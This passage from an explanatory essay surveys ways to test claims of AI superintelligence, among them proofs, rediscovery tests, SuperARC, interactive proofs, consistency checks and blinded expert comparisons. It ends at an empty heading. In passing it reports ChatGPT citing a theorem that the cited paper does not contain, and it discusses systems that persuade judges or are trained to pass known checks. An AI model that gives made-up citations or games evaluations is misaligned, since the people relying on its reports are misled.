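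Testers can also score programs by running them, but this checks only the inputs they try. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, so a million tests cover almost none of them. A formal proof can cover them all by showing that the program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. But the specification can be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

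Someone therefore has to translate the task into exact terms before S starts, and people who know the subject have to check the translation. Most tasks outside mathematics and software can't be translated this way. For example, no one can write a program-checkable specification for a good cancer trial. Proof checkers also don't measure a theorem's importance, so a system could earn a high score by proving thousands of trivial theorems. Testers avoid this by fixing the list of problems in advance, as Epoch AI did with its 68 conjectures.

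### Rediscovery and the Einstein test

Past scientific discoveries can also serve as answer keys. The "Einstein test" gives a system only what people knew before a great discovery and asks it to make the same discovery, or an equivalent one, by itself. For general relativity, the system's training text would have to stop before 1915. It would include the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A new theory of gravity that predicted the correct drift and the correct bending of starlight would pass, regardless of physicists' opinions of it.

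A system that passed would match one of the greatest human achievements. Testers could measure higher ability by choosing an earlier cut-off date for the texts. The drift in Mercury's orbit, the geometry that Einstein used and the failure to detect differences in the speed of light were all known before 1890. A system that worked out general relativity from texts of that time would be 25 years ahead of the world's physicists.

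But S itself couldn't take the test, because it was trained on modern physics and can't unlearn it on request. The company would have to train a new model on old texts alone. There are far fewer of those, so the new model would probably be much weaker than S. The company could blame a failure on the lack of text, and a pass would be strong evidence for its training method but only indirect evidence about S.

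Hindsight can also help the system too much. Einstein had to decide that gravity was worth years of work and that Newton's theory was at fault. An instruction to find a better theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit makes both decisions for the system. A single modern footnote in the training text could reveal even more. The fairest test would give the system a broad instruction, such as to find the most important errors in the physics of its time. Testers would also have to include some problems that turned out to be dead ends, so that the system couldn't assume every problem had a revolutionary solution.

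### SuperARC and measures without humans

The scoring methods above still use people as opponents, record holders or discoverers. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test of superintelligence that needs no human reference. They treat intelligence as the ability to compress observations into a short rule and use it to predict. Zenil, the senior author, told *Nautilus* that this is how science works. Astronomers, for example, collected the positions of the planets and then found a compact model that generates them.

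In the main version of the test, a model gets a short sequence of zeros and ones and has to give a formula that reproduces it. For 010101010101, it could simply copy the twelve digits. It could also list the positions of the ones, or it could find the rule "repeat 01 six times". The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model finds a real rule, ρ₂ the share for which it lists positions and ρ₃ the share it copies. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well those answers compress the sequences. Wrong answers earn nothing.

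| System | Real rules | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |

King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) concluded that leading language models were far from superintelligence. The models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't measure the systems that people now call superintelligent. Whether the test could detect superintelligence is a separate question.

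When the task is to find the rule behind a sequence, testers can generate as many new sequences as they like, at any level of difficulty. They can check a proposed rule by running it, so no expert has to agree with the answer.

But the perfect score belongs to a method that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues developed and also use to measure compression. They say it excels "by design". It searches a huge number of small programs for those that produce a given sequence. It can't write a legal brief or plan an experiment, so a perfect score isn't enough for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The test is meant to be open-ended, but its scale ends at 1, so a system that found better rules than this method couldn't score higher.

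A low score is also hard to interpret. There are 4,096 sequences of twelve binary digits, but only 2,046 binary descriptions with one to ten digits, so about half of the sequences can't be shortened by two or more digits, whatever code the descriptions use. Copying one of those sequences is close to the best possible answer, but the formula gives a copy at most a hundredth of the credit it gives a rule. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of complexity are less reliable for short sequences. They also don't necessarily expect humans to do well on such tests, so a low score doesn't show that a model is worse than people.

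SuperARC bases its main score on binary sequences because models did much better on sequences of whole numbers, probably by recognising familiar ones. This is a reasonable precaution against memorised answers, but recognising a sequence can also be a legitimate use of knowledge, as when a mathematician recognises the prime numbers. SuperARC measures how well a system describes short binary sequences, by one particular standard. Showing that it measures superintelligence would require evidence that systems with higher scores also do better at other hard intellectual work.

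### Long-term strategy and philosophy

The outcomes of long-term strategy come too late and too rarely to score well. If S advises a government on how to handle a rival power over 30 years, the tester has to wait 30 years for one result, which may be due to luck, and nobody can replay the period with different advice. Researchers can do this in a simulation. Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. If S beat every opponent, it would be a superb Freeciv player and might also be a good strategist, but the game leaves out most of what makes real strategy hard, including people who don't follow its rules.

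Philosophical questions have no outcome, even a late one, to score answers against. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, the respondents split roughly into thirds among the three main theories of ethics. If supporters of one theory wrote the answer key, most philosophers' answers would count as wrong, and S might be right to reject all three theories.

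A computer can check whether the conclusion of a philosophical argument follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used one to verify that the conclusion follows in a version of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, but an atheist can still reject the premises. The remaining options for assessing premises like these are human judges and protocols in which the tester questions the system.

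The research plans in the test of S fall in between. Judges have to decide whether a plan is promising, but S and the teams could also forecast the results of experiments that other laboratories will finish within a year. If the judges preferred S's plans but its forecasts were worse than the teams', that would be a reason to suspect that S was better at persuading than at chemistry.

| Way of scoring | Domains it covers | Main limit |
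|---|---|---|
| Contests | Chess, Go, programming contests and other games with fixed rules | Measures only the skill that the rules reward |
| Events in the world | Forecasts up to about a year ahead, fundraising, diagnosis with follow-up | Luck, delay and outcomes that reward the wrong thing |
| Machine-checked proofs and programs | Mathematics, algorithms, software with an exact specification | Someone has to state the task formally |
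| Rediscovery | Sciences with well-dated discoveries | Needs a separate model trained only on old texts |
| Compression, as in SuperARC | Finding rules in sequences | No demonstrated link to other intellectual work |
| None that avoids human opinion | Long-term strategy, philosophy, the importance of a research question | Outcomes come too late, or no outcome settles the matter |

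## Checking answers that the tester cannot follow

A tester who can't judge an answer can sometimes still catch a false claim by asking about something he has chosen at random and kept secret. Suppose a colour-blind tester has two balls that look the same to him, and a claimant says one is red and the other green. The tester puts the balls behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he brings them out and asks the claimant whether he swapped them.

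A claimant who sees two colours is right every time. If the balls are identical, she has to guess, so she is right half the time, and her chance of being right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. The tester doesn't need to see the colours, because he only has to remember what he did with the balls.

An irrelevant clue can spoil the test, as it can Fisher's tea tasting. A scratch on one ball would let the claimant pass even if both were red. Twenty right answers show that she can tell the balls apart, but not that she does it by colour.

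### Graph non-isomorphism

In mathematics, a tester can sometimes remove every irrelevant clue. A graph here is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. Someone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering. Proving that no renumbering works is harder, because there are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to renumber 100 points, and nobody knows a kind of short written proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

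Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, proved that a short conversation can show that two graphs are not isomorphic. Let graph A be a hexagon and graph B two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two lines. The party making the claim, called the prover, says that A and B are not isomorphic.

1. The tester secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B. Suppose he gets A, whose lines are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1.
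2. He renumbers the points at random. Say 1 becomes 4, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 6, 4 becomes 2, 5 stays 5 and 6 becomes 3.
3. He sends the prover the renumbered lines in order: 1–4, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6, 3–4 and 3–5.
4. The prover says which graph he started from. She can follow the lines from 1 to 4, 3, 5, 2, 6 and back to 1. One loop passes through all six points, so she answers A.
5. The tester compares her answer with his coin toss, then repeats the procedure with a new toss and a new renumbering.

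Now suppose the claim is false because A and B are both hexagons, numbered differently. There are 60 hexagons on six numbered points, and the random renumbering makes each equally likely whichever graph the tester chose. The list of lines therefore contains no information about the coin toss. However intelligent the prover is, she is right half the time, and 20 rounds will almost certainly expose her, just as in the test with the balls.

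The tester can do all this for graphs far too large for him to compare. He ends up convinced that they differ without knowing why, much as mathematicians are convinced of the Riemann hypothesis though they have no proof. But a record of 20 right answers wouldn't convince an outsider, because a friendly tester could have told the prover the result of each coin toss. So in a test of the hypothetical system S, someone independent of the company would have to toss the coins.

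The protocol requires secret coin tosses, but Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) presents another protocol for the same problem in which the prover may see them. Randomness is harder to do without, because if the prover could predict every question, she could write down all her answers in advance, and the conversation would be no more powerful than a written proof.

### IP = PSPACE and the chess-playing alien

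Computer scientists call such a conversation an interactive proof if a prover with a true claim can convince the tester with high probability, and a prover with a false claim has only a small chance of doing so, whatever she tries. Around 1990 Adi Shamir worked out exactly which questions interactive proofs can settle. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, means a tester with an ordinary computer can check the answer to any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take longer than the age of the universe.

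The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates the theorem in *PHYS771 Lecture 16* with a super-intelligent alien that comes to Earth. If the alien beats us at chess, we learn only that it plays better than we do. But it could also prove to us whether White, Black or neither side can force a win, if the rules limit the number of moves. To do this, we and the alien would turn chess into a different game, played with algebraic formulas. *Quantum Complexity Theory* (Aaronson 2008) explains that our best strategy in that game is to move at random.

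The algebra lets the tester check an enormous sum without adding it up. For a small example, let *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 2*x* + 3*y*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the total is 11, but a lying prover claims it is 12.

The tester asks the liar to add up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and leave *x* as a variable. The true result is 5*x* + 3, which gives 3 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1, for a total of 11. She needs a formula whose two values total 12, so she must send a false one, such as 6*x* + 3.

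The tester then picks a random number between 1 and 1,000, say 40, and substitutes it for *x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula is almost certain to give the wrong value. Here it gives 243 instead of 203. The liar now has to defend the new false claim that *f*(40, 0) + *f*(40, 1) = 243, and sends another false formula, such as 43*y* + 100. The tester picks a random *y*, say 7, for which the liar's formula gives 401. The tester can work out himself that *f*(40, 7) is 381, so he has caught her.

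With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the tester would need only 100 rounds. In each round, a liar has to get lucky or tell another lie, and after the last round the tester can check the liar's final answer without help.

### What interactive proofs leave out

None of these theorems applies to the claim that S plans a cancer trial better than specialists do, because that is not a statement about graphs or sums. The testers could still use the hidden coin toss. Suppose S rates one chemistry plan much better than another, and the experts see no difference. The testers pick one of the two at random, reword it and ask S which it was. If S is right in 20 rounds out of 20, it can tell the plans apart.

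But S may be recognising a phrase that survived the rewording, just as it could recognise a scratch on a ball. Even if it is responding to the chemistry, its answers don't show that the difference it detects makes one plan better. Renumbering a graph's points at random removes everything except the graph's structure, but nobody knows how to strip a research plan down to its quality alone.

The theorems also assume a prover with unlimited computing power. Aaronson notes that the prover has to keep computing exponentially large sums. Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need over 10¹⁸ years to check them all. S could be a far better chess player than any human and still be unable to prove who wins with perfect play, so its failure to give such a proof would not count against the company's claim.

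### Two answers that cannot both be right

Outside mathematics, a tester can look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed asking a model several questions whose right answers must be consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of its forecasts is wrong. The tester can detect this error without knowing anything about football, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

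"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, by checking whether its ratings of different positions are consistent. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Nobody can say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct, but even a beginner can see that some positions must have equal ratings. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the positions before and after it must have the same rating, because making that move can't change who is winning.

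| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

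Large contradictions were rare. In one, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black no chance, because the move let White go for checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm to look for positions that produced contradictions, and it found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did.

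The language models in the study contradicted themselves much more often. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. On questions that required Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, its answers broke the rule by a large margin in 58.8% of cases. Some of its forecasts implied that sports records would get worse over time. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large differences between its answers to reworded questions.

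It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to refuse bail, but a longer criminal record should never help a suspect. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. They also tested a small model that predicted human rights violations. When they reworded the fact that influenced it most, the model reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

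These language models are now very old. Newer models' results depend on the check. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple checks on the outcomes of a single event, such as whether they thought bitcoin was at least as likely to pass $200,000 as $220,000. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search news still contradicted itself when asked related questions separately.

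### Why failing counts and passing proves little

A contradiction proves that a system made a mistake. If the company claims that S's forecasts are always reliable, one contradiction refutes the claim. A claim of superintelligence is harder to refute this way, because a system can contradict itself and still be far better than any human, as the chess program Leela is at chess. People contradict themselves too. Many judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, for example. The testers should therefore give the specialist teams the same checks. If S contradicts itself more often than the specialists do in their own field, it is hard to argue that S greatly exceeds them there.

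Passing is much weaker evidence, because wrong answers can be perfectly consistent with each other. A chess engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four of the checks in the table, even though a beginner could beat it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who always says 50% would pass several of their ten checks. That forecaster would fail others, because if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%.

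One study measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents, pay out a dollar on the winner and keep 20 cents whichever party wins. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, gave substantially inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite in 58% of the pairs from forecasting websites.

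If consistent forecasters were also accurate, testers could use consistency checks to score forecasts about 2050 without waiting for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found some evidence of such a link. On one set of questions, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error. But part of that correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and the correlations for other checks varied widely. On another set of questions, violations of the rule for opposites correlated at −0.36 with error, so the models that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

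Making a forecaster consistent does not reliably make it accurate either. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing the GPT-5.1 forecasts. A language model without special training removed every contradiction they measured, but the Brier score got about 4% worse. Their own method left 10 to 18% of the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A tester who judged by consistency alone would have preferred the less accurate forecasts.

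The checks are useful for catching errors, but a company can train a system to pass any check it knows about. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the rule for opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The testers of S should therefore keep some checks secret and ask related questions in separate sessions with no shared memory, so that S can't adjust one answer to fit another.

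Police question suspects in separate rooms so that they can't coordinate their answers. Aaronson describes a mathematical counterpart, in which a tester can check what seems to be a much larger class of statements by questioning two provers that can't communicate than by questioning one. Two sessions of the claimed superintelligence are not independent, however, because they run on the same model. If the model's theory of a disease is false, both sessions will give answers that fit it, and the testers will find no contradiction.

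### An exam that the AI writes for humanity

In February 2026, 12 Grams of Carbon's blog essay *Measuring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) proposed having the AI write an exam that expert humans can't pass, even with search engines and other AI models. The AI must have the answers, and people must be able to verify and easily understand them once they see them. According to the essay, an AI that manages this "is obviously an ASI".

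With only those rules, an ordinary laptop could pass. It can generate two secret prime numbers of about 300 digits each, multiply them and give the product as a number to factor. Nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. To exclude such tricks, 12 Grams of Carbon added a fourth rule requiring the AI to be able to solve its own exam without the answer key. A reader suggested that a different AI, or a new copy of the same one, should also be able to solve it.

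Two leading models of the time tried the exam before the fourth rule existed, and neither gave a convincing response. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro posed the puzzle of finding a 20-word sentence about AI with given initial letters, a Scrabble value of 204 and character codes adding up to 14,048. Its own answer fails the last condition. The codes add up to 14,016 because the first word is capitalized, and would reach 14,048 only if it started with a lowercase letter. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule. While explaining the rule, Opus wrote that the first word broke it and that the model couldn't be its own answer key.

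Even with the fourth rule, passing the exam would not be enough to meet Bostrom's definition, because all the questions could come from number theory. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been a good exam question in early 2026, although few people would call Claude and Alpöge's answer easy to understand. The exam also leaves out most of strategy and philosophy, where people can't check the answers.

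Failing the test would be more informative than passing it. The AI may choose any subject and any question, so a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields should find at least a few questions that meet the rules. For S, the testers could ask for ten questions in different fields and have the company deposit the answers with a third party. Specialists would then get six months to work on the questions, and a new copy of S without the answers would get a fixed amount of computing to do the same.

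### Mitropolsky's Turing test for any two agents

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) suggests a version of the Turing test for any two agents, A and B. B is the judge and talks either to a copy of itself or to A pretending to be B. The choice is random, and B must say which one it talked to without being told. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if B is right no more than slightly over half the time. A counts as strictly more intelligent if it can also tell when B is pretending to be A.

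This test is attractive because the weaker party can be the judge. People can say whether they are talking to a person without understanding S's best work, and the testers can count how many of those answers are right. If S could pass as human and no human could pass as S, S would rank above us.

Imitation is a poor measure of intelligence, however, because an agent can be hard to imitate for trivial reasons. For example, two tiny programs might do nothing but ask for a password and give their own when asked. Each can recognise its own copies and expose the other, so by this measure neither is at least as intelligent as the other. This contradicts Mitropolsky's statement that any two agents are comparable. S also could not pass as either program without knowing its password, however intelligent S was.

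He hopes that the test will rank all agents in a single order. This requires that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. He proves this only under special assumptions, such as that the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. When he published the proposal in March 2026, he announced experiments with leading models but gave no results.

A model could also beat humans while falling far short of superintelligence. In five-minute chats, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. GPT-4.5 could expose a human pretending to be a model by asking for a 500-word essay within ten seconds. In five-minute chats, a model from early 2025 would therefore probably have counted as strictly more intelligent than people, even though experts still beat it at much intellectual work.

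## Hiding from the judges who produced the work

No program can check whether a research plan is good, so the test of S still needs specialists who read two plans and choose one. If they can tell which plan S wrote, their opinion of AI may affect their choice.

### How a label changes the verdict

Experimenters can measure this bias by showing people the same work under different labels. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, each labelled at random as the work of a person or of AI. People liked the pictures with the human label more and thought them more beautiful and more profound. In 2024 Moritz Reis and colleagues found a similar bias in how people judge medical advice. They had 2,280 people read the same advice, and readers who thought it came from an AI rated it less reliable and less empathetic than readers who thought it came from a doctor.

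The bias can also favour the machine. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people estimating things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. Since the direction of the bias depends on the task and the judges, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

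### Making two plans look alike

Masking starts before anyone writes a plan, when S and the teams get the same template. It might have six headings, one table, no figures, a single citation style and a limit of 2,500 words. Without the word limit, judges would soon learn that the long plan is the machine's, because S can write 50 pages as easily as five.

A clerk who isn't a judge then removes any clues that the template didn't prevent. These include file names, time stamps, bold type, typing errors, remarks such as "our laboratory has used this method since 2019", and sentences in which S mentions being a language model. The clerk follows the same written rules for both sides, because tidying only the teams' plans would create a new bias, and logs every change. The judges receive both plans at the same time, because S may finish in an hour while the teams need a week, and the delivery times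 could reveal who wrote each plan.

For each pair, a computer randomly chooses which plan half the judges see first, and the other half see the opposite order. The judges read separately and don't confer, and none of them works for the company, belongs to a team or has anything to gain from the result. A few pairs consist of two human plans or two of S's. The judges know that some pairs are like this, so they can't conclude that one plan must be S's because the other is obviously human.

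Masking with a strict template hides part of S's skill if S explains its ideas more clearly than specialists do. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, the AI did no better than practised debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand whether the claim about S covers only the ideas in a plan or also how well S presents them.

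### Asking the judges who wrote what

Judges may recognise S despite the masking. Once a judge has given her final verdict, the testers ask her which plan she thinks S wrote, how sure she is and what gave it away. If they asked earlier, she might start looking for clues to the author instead of judging quality.

The biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues published a measure for such guesses, now called Bang's blinding index, in 2004. It is the share of people who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly, and "don't know" counts as neither. The index is 1 if everyone is right, 0 if people are guessing at random and −1 if everyone is wrong. If 70% of the judges identify S's plan and 30% pick the other one, the index is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Researchers often treat anything above 0.2 as a warning that the blinding may have failed. When judges see single plans instead of pairs, the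 testers calculate one index for S's plans and another for the teams' plans. A judge who calls every plan machine-made would score 1 on S's plans and −1 on the teams', although she can't tell them apart.

In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 32 experienced clinicians each read five pairs of medical case reports. Each pair contained a published report and one that an AI system had written about the same patient, and the clinicians had to say which was the AI's. Chu and colleagues stress that 26 of the 32 were right about at most three pairs. Someone guessing by coin toss would get three or fewer right 81.25% of the time, so we would also expect 26 of 32 people to score that low by chance.

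The result fits guessing, but the threshold is too lenient to rule out a moderate ability to tell the reports apart. If the clinicians could recognise the AI's report 60% of the time, about 21 of them would still have been right in at most three pairs. The total number of correct guesses out of 160 would be more informative. Four AI models that judged pairs in the same way picked out the generated report 64% of the time, which gives an index of 0.28, so the reports did contain clues.

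The result of the test of S could still be right if the index were 0.4. Suppose S wins 75% of comparisons overall, but 90% among judges who correctly guessed which plan was S's and 40% among those who guessed wrongly. The judges may have recognised S's style and favoured the plan they thought was S's, or they may have chosen the better plan on its merits and then assumed that S had written it. Both explanations predict this pattern, so the testers can't tell which is true by grouping the judges according to their guesses.

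Testers can use a second panel to separate the effect of the plans' quality from the effect of judges' beliefs about their source. These judges see the same pairs with one plan labeled as S's, but a computer swaps the labels at random in half the cases. (The judges agree beforehand that some labels may be false.) Suppose S's plans win 78% of the time when the label is correct and 68% when it is swapped. The midpoint is 73%, and a belief about the source moves the win rate by 5 points in either direction. In the main test, 70% of the judges believed the truth and 30% the opposite, so their beliefs added 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which is the blinding index multiplied by 5. Without that bias, S would have won 73% of the time instead of 75%, still well above the bar of 60%.

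But if S wins 90% with correct labels and 40% with swapped ones, the midpoint is 65%, and 10 of S's 75 points come from bias. The margin of error might then extend below 60%, and the testers would have to improve the masking and repeat the comparison with new judges. This correction probably overstates the bias, because it assumes that a guess sways judges as much as a label does, and judges are usually less sure of their guesses.

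### First Proof and what its referees did not know

"Blind" can describe quite different arrangements. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research. They had solved these problems but not published the solutions, so no AI system could look up the answers. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to try them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six. But nobody graded the answers formally, some were nearly impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped.

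Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the systems themselves for the second batch (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They chose ten problems from fields as different as computability theory and metric geometry, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. In April the people who wrote the problems tried them on several leading models, which solved none of the ten. The organisers dropped two other candidates because their answers followed quickly from published results.

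The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic teams had built around public models. Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without human help. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented one harness from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

In early June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to referee the solutions, which carried random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, in place of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A proof with a gap could get "minor revisions" only if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone having to check the repair. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict.

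| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two grades count as a pass, ProofCouncil solved six problems and the four systems together solved seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives some scores as ranges, such as four to five for ChatGPT, because several answers were borderline between minor and major revisions. Technical faults disrupted Momus's run.

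The best proof was ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about random equations. All three referees rated it essentially flawless, and its result was slightly stronger than that of the human proof. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper that would have solved it immediately, but the paper contains no such theorem. The referees often found proofs meticulous about routine steps but vague about the hardest one.

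The referees did not know which system had written a solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from AI. Their reports refer to "the AI" and to "another, similar, AI solution". According to Moskowitz, the people who ran the systems also knew them only as A, B, C and D. The editors, who gave the final verdicts, could see which system was which. Abouzaid and colleagues call the procedure double-blind, presumably because the systems' developers didn't know who the referees were either. One referee revealed who he was by complaining that a solution cited other papers but not his. He was evidently Richard Schwartz, who had set that problem.

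A single expert, suggested by the problem's author, checked each human proof for clarity and correctness, and some authors then revised their proofs. Nobody gave these proofs one of the four grades or mixed them in with the AI solutions. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the AI systems fell short of top mathematicians. But the humans were guaranteed ten out of ten, because a problem could enter the test only if a human had already solved it. The humans had also taken as long as they liked, from a few hours for one problem to several months for another.

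First Proof was therefore a blind comparison of four AI systems, and an unblinded check of whether AI can write publishable proofs. To compare AI with people blind, the organisers could have given the human proofs animal names too and mixed them with the AI proofs. They would also have needed a common template, because differences in presentation could reveal which proofs were written by AI. For two of the problems, no AI solution contained a diagram, although mathematicians in those fields would expect one.

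### AI and human work before the same judges

For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compared finished work, such as reports and spreadsheets, by AI models and by professionals in their own occupation, without knowing who had made it. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48% of its comparisons. In December OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

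Counting ties as successes makes these figures higher than ordinary win rates. A model that wins 40%, ties 31% and loses 29% scores 71% this way. If a tie counts as half a win, as in chess, the model scores only 55.5%, which would not meet the threshold set for S.

OpenAI also found that two human expert graders gave the same verdict only about 71% of the time. If there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better piece with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, and *p* is about 0.82. With judges like these, a system that did better work every time would win only about 82% of its comparisons.

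More recently, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to compare work by five openly available models with work by professionals on GDPval's 220 public tasks. It hid the sources from the judge and balanced the order of the two pieces. Each pair of the three AI judges tested agreed in 72% to 77% of cases. The main judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases, or 72%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The best of the five models, GLM 5.2, matched or beat professionals who had worked without AI about twice as often as it matched or beat those who had used it.

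An AI judge may also prefer writing that resembles its own. In the study by Chu and colleagues, four AI judges scored reports by several models, including three of the judges. Gemini and Claude each ranked their own reports one place higher than Qwen did, the only judge without a report in the study. The margins were less than one point out of 100 and may be due to chance. The testers of S can avoid the problem by using judges unrelated to S.

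Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) masked the sources more thoroughly in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. Their AI system and 17 practising audiologists (specialists in hearing problems) interviewed the same simulated patients by text. Both sides had the same short briefing and at most 30 turns. The audiologists did not know they would be compared with an AI, so the comparison couldn't affect their effort.

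This produced two transcripts for each of 58 cases. Li and colleagues removed names and times, gave all the transcripts the same formatting and assigned them random codes. Four audiologists rated the transcripts, two for each one. They weren't told how many transcripts came from the AI, never saw both versions of a case in a row and never rated their own consultations.

The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the audiologists 2.96, and the AI scored higher in all 58 cases. It led on 20 of the 21 items the raters scored. The remaining item, whether the consultation avoided made-up information, showed no clear difference. The raters agreed only moderately (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but each favoured the AI, by 0.64 to 2.34 points.

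Li and colleagues acknowledge that blind rating can't remove one advantage the AI had. They had used the same 21 items to develop its instructions, and the audiologists never saw the list. The AI had its largest lead, 1.92 points, on an item that includes giving the patient a written plan, which is easy for a language model and slow for someone typing in a chat window. The raters may also have recognised the AI by its fluent, orderly replies. Li and colleagues don't report in the main text whether they asked the raters who had conducted each consultation, so it is hard to say how blind the raters were.

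### Readers who recognise machine writing

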